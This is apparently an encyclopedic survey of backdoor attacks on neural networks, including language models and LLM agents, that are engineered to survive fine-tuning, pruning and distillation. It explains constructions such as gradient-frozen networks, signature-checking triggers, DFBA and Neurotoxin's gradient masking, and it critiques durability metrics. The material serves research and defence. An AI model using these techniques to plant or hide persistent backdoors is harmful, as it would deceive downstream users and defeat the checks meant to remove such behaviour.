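# Backdoor attacks engineered to resist fine-tuning and purification

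## Backdoors, attempts to remove them, and how durability is measured

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden behaviour that a neural network shows only when its input contains a trigger, which is a pattern, phrase or other property that an attacker has chosen. The network behaves normally on all other inputs, so ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal the backdoor. Several research groups described such attacks in 2017, when many users already outsourced the training of their networks or downloaded trained ones from public collections. People who download a network usually fine-tune it, meaning they train it further on their own data, and this often weakened or erased early backdoors. Researchers have since built backdoors meant to survive fine-tuning. Some are also meant to survive purification, which is any treatment of a trained network that aims to remove a backdoor while keeping the network's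 accuracy.

### Two examples and the training objective

The standard image example comes from *BadNets*, by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), who trained a detector of US traffic signs to classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign whenever it carried a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. The network misclassified 90.3% of the stop signs with the square. On unmarked signs its average accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor, a gap too small to make a buyer suspicious. When the researchers photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

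In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) backdoored language models that judge whether a film review is positive or negative. When a short string of trigger tokens (words or pieces of words) follows the review, the model replies "sorry, I cannot answer that" instead of judging the review.

Most attackers plant a backdoor by ordinary training on altered data. Let $f$ be a network with weights $\theta$, the numbers that training adjusts. The attacker takes some examples from a clean data set, adds the trigger to each input and, in the usual version, replaces the correct output with the one the attacker wants. Call the untouched examples $D_c$ and the altered ones $D_b$. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, write the training objective as the average loss over the mixture:

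$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_c\cup D_b}\; \ell\big(f(x;\theta),\,y\big)$$

Here $\ell$ measures how far the network's output lies from the listed output $y$. If the altered examples make up a share $\rho$ of the data (the poisoning rate), the average splits into two parts:

$$(1-\rho)\,L_c(\theta)+\rho\,L_b(\theta)$$

A large network has enough capacity to make the clean loss $L_c$ and the backdoor loss $L_b$ small at the same time. In Gu and colleagues' handwritten-digit experiments, a poisoning rate of 10% was enough for the attack to succeed.

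### Who the attacker is

A data-poisoning attacker can alter only some of the training examples. Whoever trains the model picks the architecture, the learning rate and the number of training steps, and the backdoor has to emerge from that training run.

A supply-chain attacker trains the network and delivers it to the user. Gu and colleagues allow this attacker to add any training data, change settings such as the learning rate, or even write the weights by hand. In their setting, the user still specifies the architecture and rejects the network if its accuracy falls short on held-out data that the attacker has never seen. The attacker has no further influence after delivery, and Cui and colleagues assume that the attacker neither controls nor foresees what the user will train the model on next.

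The remaining attacker takes part in federated learning. A central server sends the current model to a random selection of devices, each device trains it on private data and returns its changes, and the server averages those changes into the next version. According to *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018), a compromised participant controls its local data, its local training procedure and the weights it submits, and can change all of these from round to round. It does not control the averaging or the training on honest devices. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, attackers who controlled their submitted weights needed only 8 compromised participants to reach 50% accuracy on the backdoor task, while attackers who only poisoned their data needed 400. In an example from *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022), such a backdoor could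 make a phone keyboard complete "people from New York" with "are rude".

These differences limit what an experiment can prove about durability. The survival of a backdoor made by setting weights by hand is not evidence of what someone with access to a few thousand training examples could achieve. The later training also differs. A supply-chain attacker's backdoor has to survive the user's fine-tuning, which may be short, while a backdoor planted by a federated attacker who then drops out has to survive every honest update that follows.

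### Why clean training can erase a backdoor

Fine-tuning on clean data lowers $L_c$ alone. No triggered input appears in the data, so $L_b$ has dropped out of the objective and a change of weights that ruins the backdoor costs nothing. A little calculus makes the point more exact. Training moves the weights a small step of size $\varepsilon$ against the gradient of the clean loss (the direction in which that loss rises fastest), and to first order the backdoor loss then changes by

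$$\Delta L_b \approx -\varepsilon\,\nabla L_b\cdot\nabla L_c$$

If the two gradients point in opposing directions, the product is negative and the backdoor loss goes up. If they are perpendicular, the step barely changes the backdoor loss, and if they are aligned, clean training strengthens the backdoor. For an ordinary backdoor, nobody has arranged the gradients, and the behaviour tends to decay over thousands of steps.

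Catastrophic forgetting occurs when a network trained on a new task loses its performance on an old one. In *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*, Pham, Ta and colleagues (2024) identify it as the main reason fine-tuning works as a defence. They measured the networks on a straight line between the weights of a backdoored image classifier and those of its fine-tuned version. Toward the fine-tuned weights, the clean loss stayed flat while the backdoor loss rose and the attack's success rate fell almost to zero. Plain training on clean data had therefore found weights that did the clean task just as well without the backdoor. For federated learning, Zhang and colleagues describe a toy example in which the backdoor depends on a single weight. In each round after the attacker leaves, an honest update may push that weight back, so the chance that the backdoor is still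 intact shrinks with each round.

None of this guarantees that the backdoor is removed. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, pointed out that backdoors often use neurons that clean inputs do not activate. Gradient descent does not change the weights of a neuron that no training input activates, so fine-tuning on clean data can leave these neurons unchanged. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) tracked four attacks during fine-tuning and reported that the clean loss kept falling while the weights stayed in the region where the backdoor loss is low.

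Fine-tuning removes some backdoors faster than others. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) describes adapting a backdoored classifier of German traffic signs to Belgian ones. A BadNets-type backdoor faded slowly, while a "handcrafted" one was gone after one epoch (a single pass through the data). The choice of clean data can matter as much as the type of backdoor. In *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (2023), a backdoor in the language model GPT-Neo-2.7B succeeded on 97% of triggered inputs before fine-tuning. That rate fell to 6% after further training on books, 13% after training on web text, and only 37% after training on Wikipedia articles. The number of steps needed to remove the backdoor did not seem to depend on how long the attacker had trained it in.

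### The main kinds of purification

In most of this literature, the defender has a small set of clean data, can change the network's weights, and does not know the trigger.

**Plain fine-tuning** continues ordinary training on the clean data. Defenders can strengthen it by distorting the inputs. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes one method that adds random noise to each image to try to move the weights further from their backdoored values. Newer versions change the training rule, for example by using sharpness-aware minimization or by pushing the network's internal features away from those of the backdoored model (feature shift tuning).

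**Fine-tuning with a teacher** adds a second network as a guide. In the method of Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation* (NAD for short), the defender first fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored network on the clean data. This copy becomes the teacher and stays fixed. The original network, now the student, trains on the same data with a loss that has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{CE}+\beta\sum_{l}\left\|\frac{A(F_T^l)}{\|A(F_T^l)\|_2}-\frac{A(F_S^l)}{\|A(F_S^l)\|_2}\right\|_2$$

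$\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the usual classification loss. $A(F^l)$ is an attention map, which records how strongly stage $l$ of the network responds to each part of the image, and the subscripts $T$ and $S$ stand for teacher and student. The sum therefore penalises the student for responding strongly to regions where the teacher responds weakly, and $\beta$ sets the weight of that penalty. With 5% of the clean training data, the method cut the average success rate of six attacks from 99.04% to 7.22%. This is a little surprising, since the teacher was itself derived from the backdoored network.

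NAD is a form of **distillation**, in which one network (the student) is trained to imitate another (the teacher). The defender hopes that the useful behaviour transfers but the backdoor does not. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022) judged in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation* that NAD still left too much of the backdoor in place. They train the student to match the teacher's attention maps and also the relations between maps of different orders.

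**Pruning** deletes neurons. Liu and colleagues run clean inputs through the network, record each neuron's average activity, and remove neurons, starting with the least active, until clean accuracy starts to drop. This cut the success rate of a speech-recognition backdoor from 77% to 13%. They then designed an attack that forces the clean task and the backdoor into the same neurons, after which pruning could reach the same protection only by giving up 55% of clean accuracy. To counter this attack, they proposed fine-pruning, which prunes the network and then fine-tunes it. Pruning removes backdoors from inactive neurons, while a backdoor in active neurons is vulnerable to fine-tuning because clean data activate those neurons and so change their weights.

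**Trigger reconstruction followed by unlearning** estimates the unknown trigger, then trains the model to ignore it. *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (2023) describes the best-known version, Neural Cleanse. For each class, the defender searches for the smallest change that pushes inputs of all kinds into that class. A class that needs an abnormally small change is the likely target, and the defender treats that change as the trigger. The defender then adds it to clean examples, keeps their true labels and retrains. This directly trains the model to classify triggered inputs correctly, so removing the backdoor no longer depends on incidental forgetting. The weak point is the reconstruction, because, as Xu and colleagues note, nothing guarantees that the recovered trigger is the real one.

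### Measures of success and durability

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's chosen output. Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without the trigger. A purification method has to lower ASR without lowering clean accuracy much, since destroying the network would also remove the backdoor.

Some attacks are untargeted, meaning they are designed to cause any error rather than a particular output, and these need a different formula. Liu and colleagues use one minus the ratio of accuracy on triggered inputs to accuracy on clean inputs. The result is not comparable with an ordinary ASR, because every mistake counts as a success.

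A low ASR also has to be compared with a baseline. Suppose a task has ten equally common classes and a clean network is right 94% of the time, with its errors spread evenly. If an evaluator puts the trigger on every test image, the network will assign about 10% of them to the attacker's target class, because a tenth of the images belong to that class. If the evaluator first removes the images that belong to the target class, the same network scores about 0.7%. An ASR of 8% can thus mean complete removal under the first protocol and a partly surviving backdoor under the second. Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, reached an ASR of 8.1% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and considered this in line with clean behaviour. The safest baseline is one measured on the clean model. The untouched GPT-Neo model produced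 the attacker's output on 6% of triggered inputs, so the model that ended at 6% after training on books had returned to the normal rate.

To express durability in one number, Cui and colleagues use the persistence ratio:

$$\text{persistence ratio}=\frac{\text{ASR after later training}}{\text{ASR before it}}$$

This ratio can mislead badly. One attack in their comparison, BadEdit, writes a backdoor directly into a model's weights. On the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B it had an ASR of 53% at release and 54% after the user fine-tuned on clean data for the same task. The ratio is 54/53, or about 1.02, which their table reports as a persistence of 100%. The backdoor had indeed survived, but it failed on 46% of attempts, almost half. (Chance does not explain the 54%. The task has two labels, but the attacker's output is a refusal, which an honest model would rarely give.)

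The ratio can rank two attacks in the opposite order to their success rates after fine-tuning. On LLaMA3.2-1B, BadEdit went from 49% to 53% and again scored 100%. A rival attack with an optimised trigger fell from 100% to 77% and so scored 77%, although it was still much more dangerous than BadEdit at that point. After a further round of fine-tuning on unrelated tasks, the rival dropped to 29% while BadEdit stood at 55%, so the ratio had reflected a real difference in stability. Readers need both success rates to interpret the ratio.

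Chance level can also inflate the persistence ratio. The GPT-Neo backdoor that fell from 97% to 6% has a ratio of about 6%, even though 6% is the chance level and none of the backdoor's measurable effect remains. Subtracting this baseline from both numbers gives the correct ratio, zero.

In federated learning the natural measure is time. Zhang and colleagues define the lifespan of a backdoor by counting training rounds $t$ from the attacker's departure:

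$$l=\max\{\,t : \alpha(\theta_t,\hat D)>\kappa\,\}$$

where $\alpha$ is the model's accuracy on the attacker's poisoned data $\hat D$ and $\kappa$ is a threshold, 50% by default. In a next-word prediction task, an ordinary backdoor fell below 50% after 11 rounds and reached zero after 24. Their own attack, which stores the backdoor in rarely changed weights, stayed above 50% for 67 rounds and above zero for more than 170. The size of the advantage depends on the threshold, and a lifespan in rounds means little without the learning rate and the data of the honest participants. The formula also picks out the last round above the threshold, while the wording around it speaks of the first round below, and the two come apart when a backdoor dips and recovers.

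All of these measures capture only how the network responds to the trigger at one moment. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, took purified image classifiers with low ASR and fine-tuned them for a few epochs on data containing a few poisoned samples. In most cases ASR rose back above 80%, while networks that had never held a backdoor resisted the same fine-tuning. Sha and colleagues saw a milder form of this effect when they reinstalled a removed backdoor in two epochs, compared with seven for a first installation in a clean network. Part of the backdoor evidently remains after the trigger stops working, although an attacker who cannot retrain the model needs another way to exploit it.

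In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) studied agents, which are language models that act through software tools. They installed a second, known backdoor on top of an unknown one, as a defender might, to see whether it would overwrite the original. In 115 experiments it erased about 56% of the originals. In some of the other cases, the old trigger still worked but set off the new backdoor's action. Measured by the original backdoor's ASR, these cases would count as successes for the defence, so the researchers also track which action each trigger causes. They also report a false-trigger rate, the share of inputs without the trigger on which the agent performs the malicious action anyway.

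### The early dispute over plain fine-tuning

Between 2018 and 2022, researchers disagreed on whether a defender needs anything beyond plain fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues concluded in 2018 that neither fine-tuning nor pruning is enough alone, and Li and colleagues agreed in 2021. Sha and colleagues cited both papers for this view but argued that fine-tuning alone is enough, although the measurements in the three papers conflict less than the conclusions.

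| Source | Backdoor | ASR before | ASR after plain fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues | Face recognition | 100% | 0% |
| Liu and colleagues | Speech recognition | 77% | 43.5% |
| Liu and colleagues | Traffic signs (untargeted) | 99.1% | 92.1% |
| Li and colleagues | Average of six image attacks | 99.0% | 37.4% |
| Sha and colleagues | BadNets, network moved to a new task | 94.5% | 22.1% |
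| Sha and colleagues | Blended trigger, same task | 99.8% | 97.8% |

In all three works, the result depended heavily on the backdoor. Liu and colleagues and Sha and colleagues each found some backdoors that plain fine-tuning removed or weakened and at least one that it barely affected. Li and colleagues found that it weakened all six backdoors they tested, but the remaining success rates ranged from 9% to 75%. The face-recognition result fits poorly with the silent-neuron explanation that Liu and colleagues gave for the failures, since that backdoor also relied on neurons that were inactive on clean faces, yet fine-tuning removed it. Li and colleagues suspected that their fine-tuning worked as well as it did because of the routine cropping and padding of training images, which may have produced shapes resembling some of the triggers.

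Sha and colleagues showed that removing a backdoor by fine-tuning also depends on the learning rate, the size of each training step. With the small rate used in the original training, the backdoor was still there after 100 epochs. At a rate of 0.1, it disappeared within one epoch, but clean accuracy fell. Their "super-fine-tuning" alternates between large and small rates to remove the backdoor while preserving clean accuracy, and it reduced the ASR of the stubborn blended backdoor in the table to 8.1%. The claim that fine-tuning is "all you need" therefore depends on using a particular schedule and having enough clean data. With a tenth of the data and the same peak rate, the blended backdoor still had an ASR of 95.4%. Tripling the peak rate removed almost all the backdoors in that low-data setting, but lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.9% to 88.1%.

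The question also arises for language models. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) cites several works that explore clean fine-tuning as a lightweight defence, and one in which the poisoning survived later training.

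## Proofs and hand-built networks: backdoors that training cannot reach

A backdoor survives any amount of fine-tuning if the clean loss has zero gradient with respect to the weights the backdoor depends on, because no training step changes those weights. Several constructions aim for this condition, and they assume a supply-chain attacker, who in some cases also chooses the network's structure. Most rely on a proof or on an argument from the network's design.

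### A network that gradient descent cannot change

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, showed that an attacker can freeze any network in this way. They define persistence for one particular setting of the weights. A network with weights $\theta$ is persistent for a loss $\ell$ if

$$\nabla \ell(\theta)=0$$

so that gradient descent, started from $\theta$, never moves. Their theorem starts from an arbitrary network $N$ with $d$ layers. It guarantees a second network $N'$ with $d+1$ layers, larger only by a constant factor, that gives the same output as $N$ on every input and is persistent for every loss. The attacker can construct $N'$ quickly, in time proportional to the size of $N$. Nothing here is specific to backdoors. If $N$ happens to contain one, $N'$ contains it too, and gradient descent cannot remove it.

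The proof applies error correction to weights. In communication, a sender can repeat a message so that the receiver recovers it even if part of it arrives damaged. The attacker likewise places three identical copies of $N$ side by side, feeds them the same input, and adds one output node that takes the majority of their answers. The proof uses perceptrons, units that output 1 when a weighted sum of their inputs reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. If the copies output $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$, the final node outputs 1 when

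$$1\cdot v_1+1\cdot v_2+1\cdot v_3\;\ge\;\tfrac32$$

If $N$ outputs 1 on some input, all three copies output 1 and the sum is 3. Changing one weight in one copy may change that copy's output to 0, but the sum is still 2 and the network still outputs 1. If $N$ outputs 0, a single change can raise the sum to 1 at most, which is below 3/2. The final node's own weights can also change without affecting the output. As long as the copies agree, its threshold can lie anywhere between 0 and 3, or any one of its coefficients can fall from 1 to just above −1/2. A small change to any single weight therefore never alters the output, so the derivative of the output with respect to each weight is zero. By the chain rule, the same is true of any loss computed from that output.

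### What the theorem covers

A perceptron's output is constant except where it jumps between 0 and 1, so a network of perceptrons has zero derivatives almost everywhere, even without the extra copies. This is one reason practitioners train networks with smoother units. The copies add protection against a large change to any one weight.

The chain-rule step covers only losses computed from the network's output, not "every loss". Weight decay, a routine addition to training that shrinks the weights a little at each step, depends on the weights directly and has its own gradient. Practitioners often exempt thresholds from it, so it could shrink the final node's three coefficients while leaving the threshold at 3/2. Once the coefficients drop below 1/2, even three agreeing copies sum to less than 3/2, and the node outputs 0 for every input. The argument also doesn't cover neural attention distillation,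 whose loss compares the responses of intermediate layers. Changing one weight can alter those responses without changing the final output.

The theorem gives no guarantee against pruning, which usually removes many neurons at once. The three copies may not help at all here, because they are identical. A defender who ranks neurons by their average activity on clean inputs, as Liu and colleagues do, gets the same value for the corresponding neuron in each copy and will tend to delete all three, leaving no intact majority. The theorem also gives no guarantee against re-initializing a layer (replacing its trained weights with random ones) or adding noise to the whole network, since both change many weights at once. A particular backdoor might still survive any of these treatments.

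A user would probably notice a network like $N'$. The theorem freezes the clean task along with the backdoor, so anyone who fine-tuned $N'$ for a new purpose would see that neither the training loss nor the weights changed. Most people would discard the model as broken. Someone who fine-tunes as a precaution, on a task the network already performs well, expects little improvement and might miss the problem. But comparing the weights before and after would reveal it, as would the threefold repetition in the network's structure. Goldwasser and colleagues had in mind a user who does not examine the weights. Their theorem shows that gradient descent cannot be guaranteed to clean every network, but it does not produce a useful, trainable model with a permanent backdoor.

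### Backdoors that check a digital signature

The same paper contains a construction that comes closer to such a model, because it freezes only the part of the network that holds the backdoor. It relies on digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign a message, anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and nobody without the secret key can feasibly produce a valid one. The attacker takes an ordinary classifier $f$ and adds a component that checks signatures. Split the input into a main part $m$, one bit $y$, and a part $s$ as long as a signature. The backdoored classifier is then

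$$\tilde f(m,y,s)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if } s \text{ is a valid signature of } (m,y)\\[2pt] f(m,y,s) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

To use the backdoor, the attacker sets $y$ to select the output, signs $(m,y)$ and writes the signature into $s$. With signatures of $n$ bits, this changes at most $n+1$ coordinates of the input. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that outsources its loan classifier to a dishonest supplier. For a fee, the supplier could tell applicants how to guarantee approval by changing a few insignificant digits of the requested amount.

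This trigger is different for every input, and seeing many triggered inputs does not help an outsider make a new one. Even with a full description of the network, no efficient search can find an input on which $\tilde f$ and $f$ disagree. A defender therefore cannot purify the network by reconstructing triggers and training against them. However, someone who reads the weights carefully might recognise the checking component and remove it.

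Goldwasser and colleagues argue that most natural versions of this backdoor also survive gradient descent. The user's fine-tuning data contain no valid signatures, because nobody without the key can make them, so the checking component produces the same negative result on every example. If that component ends in a threshold unit or a ReLU (a unit that outputs zero whenever its input is negative), small changes to its weights do not affect its output, and the gradient for those weights is zero. The ordinary classifier next to it continues to learn, so fine-tuning appears to work as expected.

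They offer this as an intuition and prove a generalisation of it, the theorem about frozen networks. The intuition is convincing for weights inside the checking component. But other weights combine the component's result with the ordinary classifier's answer, and these are in use on every clean input. A proof for a trainable network would have to show that fine-tuning these weights does not disconnect the backdoor. Pruning is a more obvious danger, since fine-pruning targets components that are inactive on clean data.

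### Smoothing at evaluation time

If a defender may be unable to find a backdoor or train it away, one remaining option is to leave the weights alone and change how the network is used. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence that adds random noise to each input, runs the network on several noisy versions and averages the results:

$$\bar f(x)=\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[f(x+z)\big]$$

Here $z$ is noise of typical size $\sigma$. When two inputs are much closer together than $\sigma$, their noisy versions cover almost the same region, so the network's average outputs over them are almost equal. An attacker who changes the input by much less than $\sigma$ therefore cannot move the averaged output far, even if the attacker designed the network. Keeping the classifier accurate does require assuming that nearby inputs mostly have the same correct answer, which the user can check on test data. The defence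 needs only a fixed number of extra runs per input.

The user cannot raise $\sigma$ indefinitely, because larger noise blurs real distinctions between inputs and lowers accuracy, and the guarantee does not hold against an attacker whose changes are much larger than $\sigma$. An attacker who knows $\sigma$ in advance can prepare for it, for instance by storing the signature in an error-correcting code that stays readable under the noise. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, plant backdoors in networks that the developer has deliberately made unreadable to protect trade secrets. Noise would destroy their image-type triggers, which sit in the least significant bits of the input, and a second language model that corrects spelling could destroy text triggers hidden in a pattern of typos. Kalavasis and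 colleagues expect that modified attacks could get around both defences. Smoothing can still force the attacker to make larger changes, which other checks are more likely to catch.

### A backdoor in random features

The signature backdoor resists detection by queries but not necessarily by inspection. For one special type of network, Goldwasser and colleagues built a backdoor that no efficient test can detect even with access to every weight, provided that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe. The network uses random Fourier features. Its first layer computes

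$$\phi_i(x)=\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+p_i)\big)$$

with random $g_i$ and $p_i$ that training does not touch. Training sets only the output weights $a_i$, and the classification is the sign of $\sum_i a_i\phi_i(x)$. The attacker draws each $g_i$ from a distribution that looks like ordinary random noise, except that its inner product with a secret vector $k$ is always extremely close to a half-integer such as 3/2 or 7/2. Adding $k$ to an input then shifts the angle inside each cosine by an odd multiple of $\pi$, which gives

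$$\phi_i(x+k)\approx-\phi_i(x)$$

Every feature changes sign, and so does the classification.

Under this formula, the sign flips for any output weights $a_i$, except on inputs very close to the decision boundary, so retraining only the output layer cannot remove the backdoor. Updating the first layer might remove it, because nothing in the clean loss keeps $\langle g_i,k\rangle$ near a half-integer, and a drift of one quarter is enough to break the relation for that feature. Goldwasser and colleagues left open how far such backdoors can be made to survive gradient descent.

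In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (September 2026) built this construction with ordinary numerical software for Python. On inputs with 64 dimensions, adding the secret vector flipped 86.9% of classifications. A stricter half-integer condition raised this to 99.8%, while a random vector flipped about 49%, as expected by chance. None of their six statistical comparisons distinguished the backdoored network from a clean one. They did not test further training or the smoothing defence, although they note that both tests would need only more experiments and no new theory. Their work shows that the attack is practical to build at small scale, but adds no evidence about its durability beyond that in the 2022 paper.

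### Backdoors in the architecture

An attacker can keep a backdoor out of the weights by building it into the architecture, the arrangement of operations that use the weights. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar and colleagues add a link between the input and the output, with operations along it that respond to the trigger. Training changes the weights but not the architecture, so the link remains even if the user re-initializes every weight and retrains from scratch, a case the three-copy theorem does not cover. Bober-Irizar and colleagues report that their backdoors survived such retraining in image classifiers.

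The backdoor works only if the victim adopts the altered architecture, for example by reusing published model code. Anyone who compares that code with the standard design can find the additional link. Rebuilding the model in a trusted implementation of the standard architecture should remove the backdoor even when retraining does not, and it doesn't require searching for the trigger.

### Weights set by hand

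Hong, Carlini and Kurakin kept the standard architecture and edited the weights of a trained classifier directly. Their "handcrafted" attack uses a set of clean examples to decide which weights to change and by how much. *Data Free Backdoor Attacks*, by Cao, Jia and colleagues, reports that Hong, Carlini and Kurakin found the attack more robust to defences than backdoors planted by data poisoning. Cao, Jia and colleagues then tested it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. With 10,000 training images to guide the edits, the attack reached an ASR of 94.59% and lowered clean accuracy from 96.49% to 95.29%. The ASR then declined as fine-tuning continued and, in a separate test, as the defender pruned more neurons.

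The handcrafted backdoor was also the first to disappear in the traffic-sign experiment by Bober-Irizar and colleagues. Both results warrant some caution because they come from researchers who were presenting a rival attack. But they fit the theory, since setting a weight by hand offers no protection if clean inputs still produce a gradient for it.

### DFBA: a proof of survival and its assumptions

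The attack that Cao and colleagues propose, called DFBA, tries to make those gradients exactly zero. It needs no data and no training. The attacker selects one neuron in each layer except the last, so that the chosen neurons form a path through the network, and rewrites their weights. The first neuron acts as a switch. It responds only to the pixels that the trigger will cover, by default a block of 4 × 4 in the corner of the image. Let $w_j$ be its weight for pixel $j$. The attacker sets the trigger's pixel $\delta_j$ to the highest allowed value where $w_j$ is positive and to the lowest where it is not, then adjusts the neuron's bias so that its output on an image $x$ is

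$$s_1(x)=\max\Big(0,\;\lambda-\sum_j\big|w_j(x_j-\delta_j)\big|\Big)$$

A triggered image matches $\delta$ exactly, so the switch outputs $\lambda$, which is 0.1 by default. If an image differs from the trigger by a weighted total of $\lambda$ or more, the switch outputs zero and no signal travels along the path. Each later neuron on the path multiplies the signal by a constant, and the output layer uses the amplified signal to raise the score of the target class and lower all others.

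Accidental activation is very unlikely. For uniformly random pixels, 16 trigger pixels, $\lambda=1$ and weights of size at least 1, its probability is at most $3.13\times10^{-9}$. Real images are not random pixels, so Cao and colleagues also counted activations among clean test images. They found one in a set of 10,000 clothing pictures and none in any other combination of network and data set, including 50,000 photographs from ImageNet. The attack had an ASR of 100% throughout and reduced clean accuracy by less than 3 points.

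The proposition's claim about removal is that fine-tuning does not change the weights of the path's neurons if no fine-tuning image activates the path. The proof also assumes that these neurons receive no signals from neurons outside the path. The mechanism is the same as in the signature backdoor, except that a fixed pattern of pixels replaces the cryptography. The argument again does not cover weight decay.

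In their summary, Cao and colleagues describe the backdoor as provably unremovable by various defences, but their proposition on removal covers only fine-tuning. They acknowledge that a defender can prune neurons that barely activate on clean data. To resist fine-pruning, they use an adapted version with large random weights in the switch, so that clean images also activate the path, though much less strongly than triggered ones. Clean images then produce gradients along the path, so the proposition no longer applies. In experiments on MNIST, the adapted version kept an ASR of 100% through 50 epochs of fine-tuning, but the proof covers only the original version, which a defender can attack by pruning.

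### DFBA in an independent test

Xu and colleagues included DFBA in their 2025 comparison of attacks and defences, using a ResNet-18 (a standard 18-layer image network) on CIFAR-10. The ASR before treatment was 100%, as in the original tests, but several results after treatment were very different.

| Treatment | ASR afterwards, Cao and colleagues (MNIST) | ASR afterwards, Xu and colleagues (CIFAR-10) |
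| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain fine-tuning | Remained high over 50 epochs | 10.10% |
| Fine-pruning | Remained high (adapted version) | 0.03% |
| Pruning of unusually sensitive channels | Remained high (adapted version) | 9.57% |
| I-BAU | 100% | 100% |

I-BAU searches for input changes that mislead the network and trains the network to resist them. It failed in both studies.

An ASR of 10.10% is chance level if the evaluators included images of the target class. Other attacks in the same test fell to around 1% after fine-tuning, which suggests that the evaluators usually left those images out. If they did so here, a small part of the backdoor survived. Either way, fine-tuning removed most of it.

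The proof does not cover pruning, so the fine-pruning result does not contradict it. Xu and colleagues ran each attack with its default settings except where they state otherwise, so they probably tested the standard version of DFBA. In that version, the backdoor path is inactive on clean images, so it would be among the first things that fine-pruning deletes.

The fine-tuning result is harder to reconcile with the proposition, which predicts no change at all. Either one of the proposition's conditions failed, or something other than the gradient changed the network. The first condition to doubt is that no fine-tuning image activates the path. The backdoored ResNet-18 in the 2025 comparison started at 88.99% clean accuracy, against 91.33% for the one that Cao and colleagues made for the same data set. A path that responds to clean images could explain the lower accuracy, but so could a weaker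 network to begin with.

There is also evidence against this explanation. The defender fine-tuned on only 500 images, 1% of the training data, while Cao and colleagues found that none of 10,000 test images activated the path in their own ResNet-18. If clean images activated the path as rarely in the later test, fine-tuning on 500 of them should not have changed it. I-BAU also retrains the weights, yet it left the ASR at 100%. Batch normalization could be involved instead. This standard component of a ResNet rescales each channel using running averages, which change during fine-tuning even where every gradient is zero. Counting how many of the fine-tuning images activate the path, after any cropping or flipping, would show whether the assumption failed.

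## Experiments on storing a backdoor in rarely changed parameters

A backdoor can survive later training even if the gradients of its weights on clean data are only small, not exactly zero. An attacker who cannot redesign the network can therefore look for weights that other people's training barely changes. The evidence for this approach comes from experiments, which show how long particular backdoors lasted under particular training but cannot establish that any of them is permanent.

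### Neurotoxin: avoiding the weights that honest users change

Neurotoxin, the federated-learning attack by Zhang and colleagues, exploits the known tendency of a small number of weights to account for most of the length of a typical gradient in neural network training. If these are roughly the same weights from round to round, an attacker can use the last update to the shared model to predict which weights honest users will change most in the next round.

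Let $g$ be the combined update from the previous round, and let $S_k(g)$ be the $k$% of weights with the largest entries in $g$, ignoring their signs. The attacker trains on poisoned data $\hat D$ as usual, but sets the gradient to zero for every weight in that set:

$$\hat g_i=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } i\in S_k(g)\\[2pt] \partial L(\theta,\hat D)/\partial\theta_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

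This adds one line of code to an existing attack, and setting $k=0$ gives the ordinary attack. In a hypothetical network with five weights, an attacker who masks the top 40% masks two weights.

| Weight | Honest change in the last round | Change the backdoor needs | Honest rounds to undo it | Change after masking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +0.90 | −0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.05 | +0.40 | 8 | +0.40 |
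| 3 | +0.30 | −0.20 | 1 | −0.20 |
| 4 | +0.02 | −0.30 | 15 | −0.30 |
| 5 | −0.60 | +0.10 | 1 | 0 |

The fourth column assumes the worst case for the attacker, in which honest users make the same change every round and that change always counteracts the backdoor. Weights 1 and 5 account for 93% of the squared length of the honest update, so the attacker doesn't change them. It then continues training the other three weights to compensate. A single honest round can still reverse the change to weight 3. Masking that weight too would leave only weights 2 and 4, which might be too few to produce the backdoor.

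### How long the backdoors lasted

Zhang and colleagues simulated federated training on ten tasks. Four used text (predicting the next word in Reddit posts with two models, and judging the sentiment of tweets and film reviews), and six used images of objects or handwritten characters. In most experiments, the server selected 10 devices per round out of 1,000 to 8,000. The attacker controlled one of the ten in each round it attacked, for at least 40 rounds. The server always used norm clipping, a defence that shrinks any update larger than a set limit, so the attacker could not overwhelm the honest devices with one large update.

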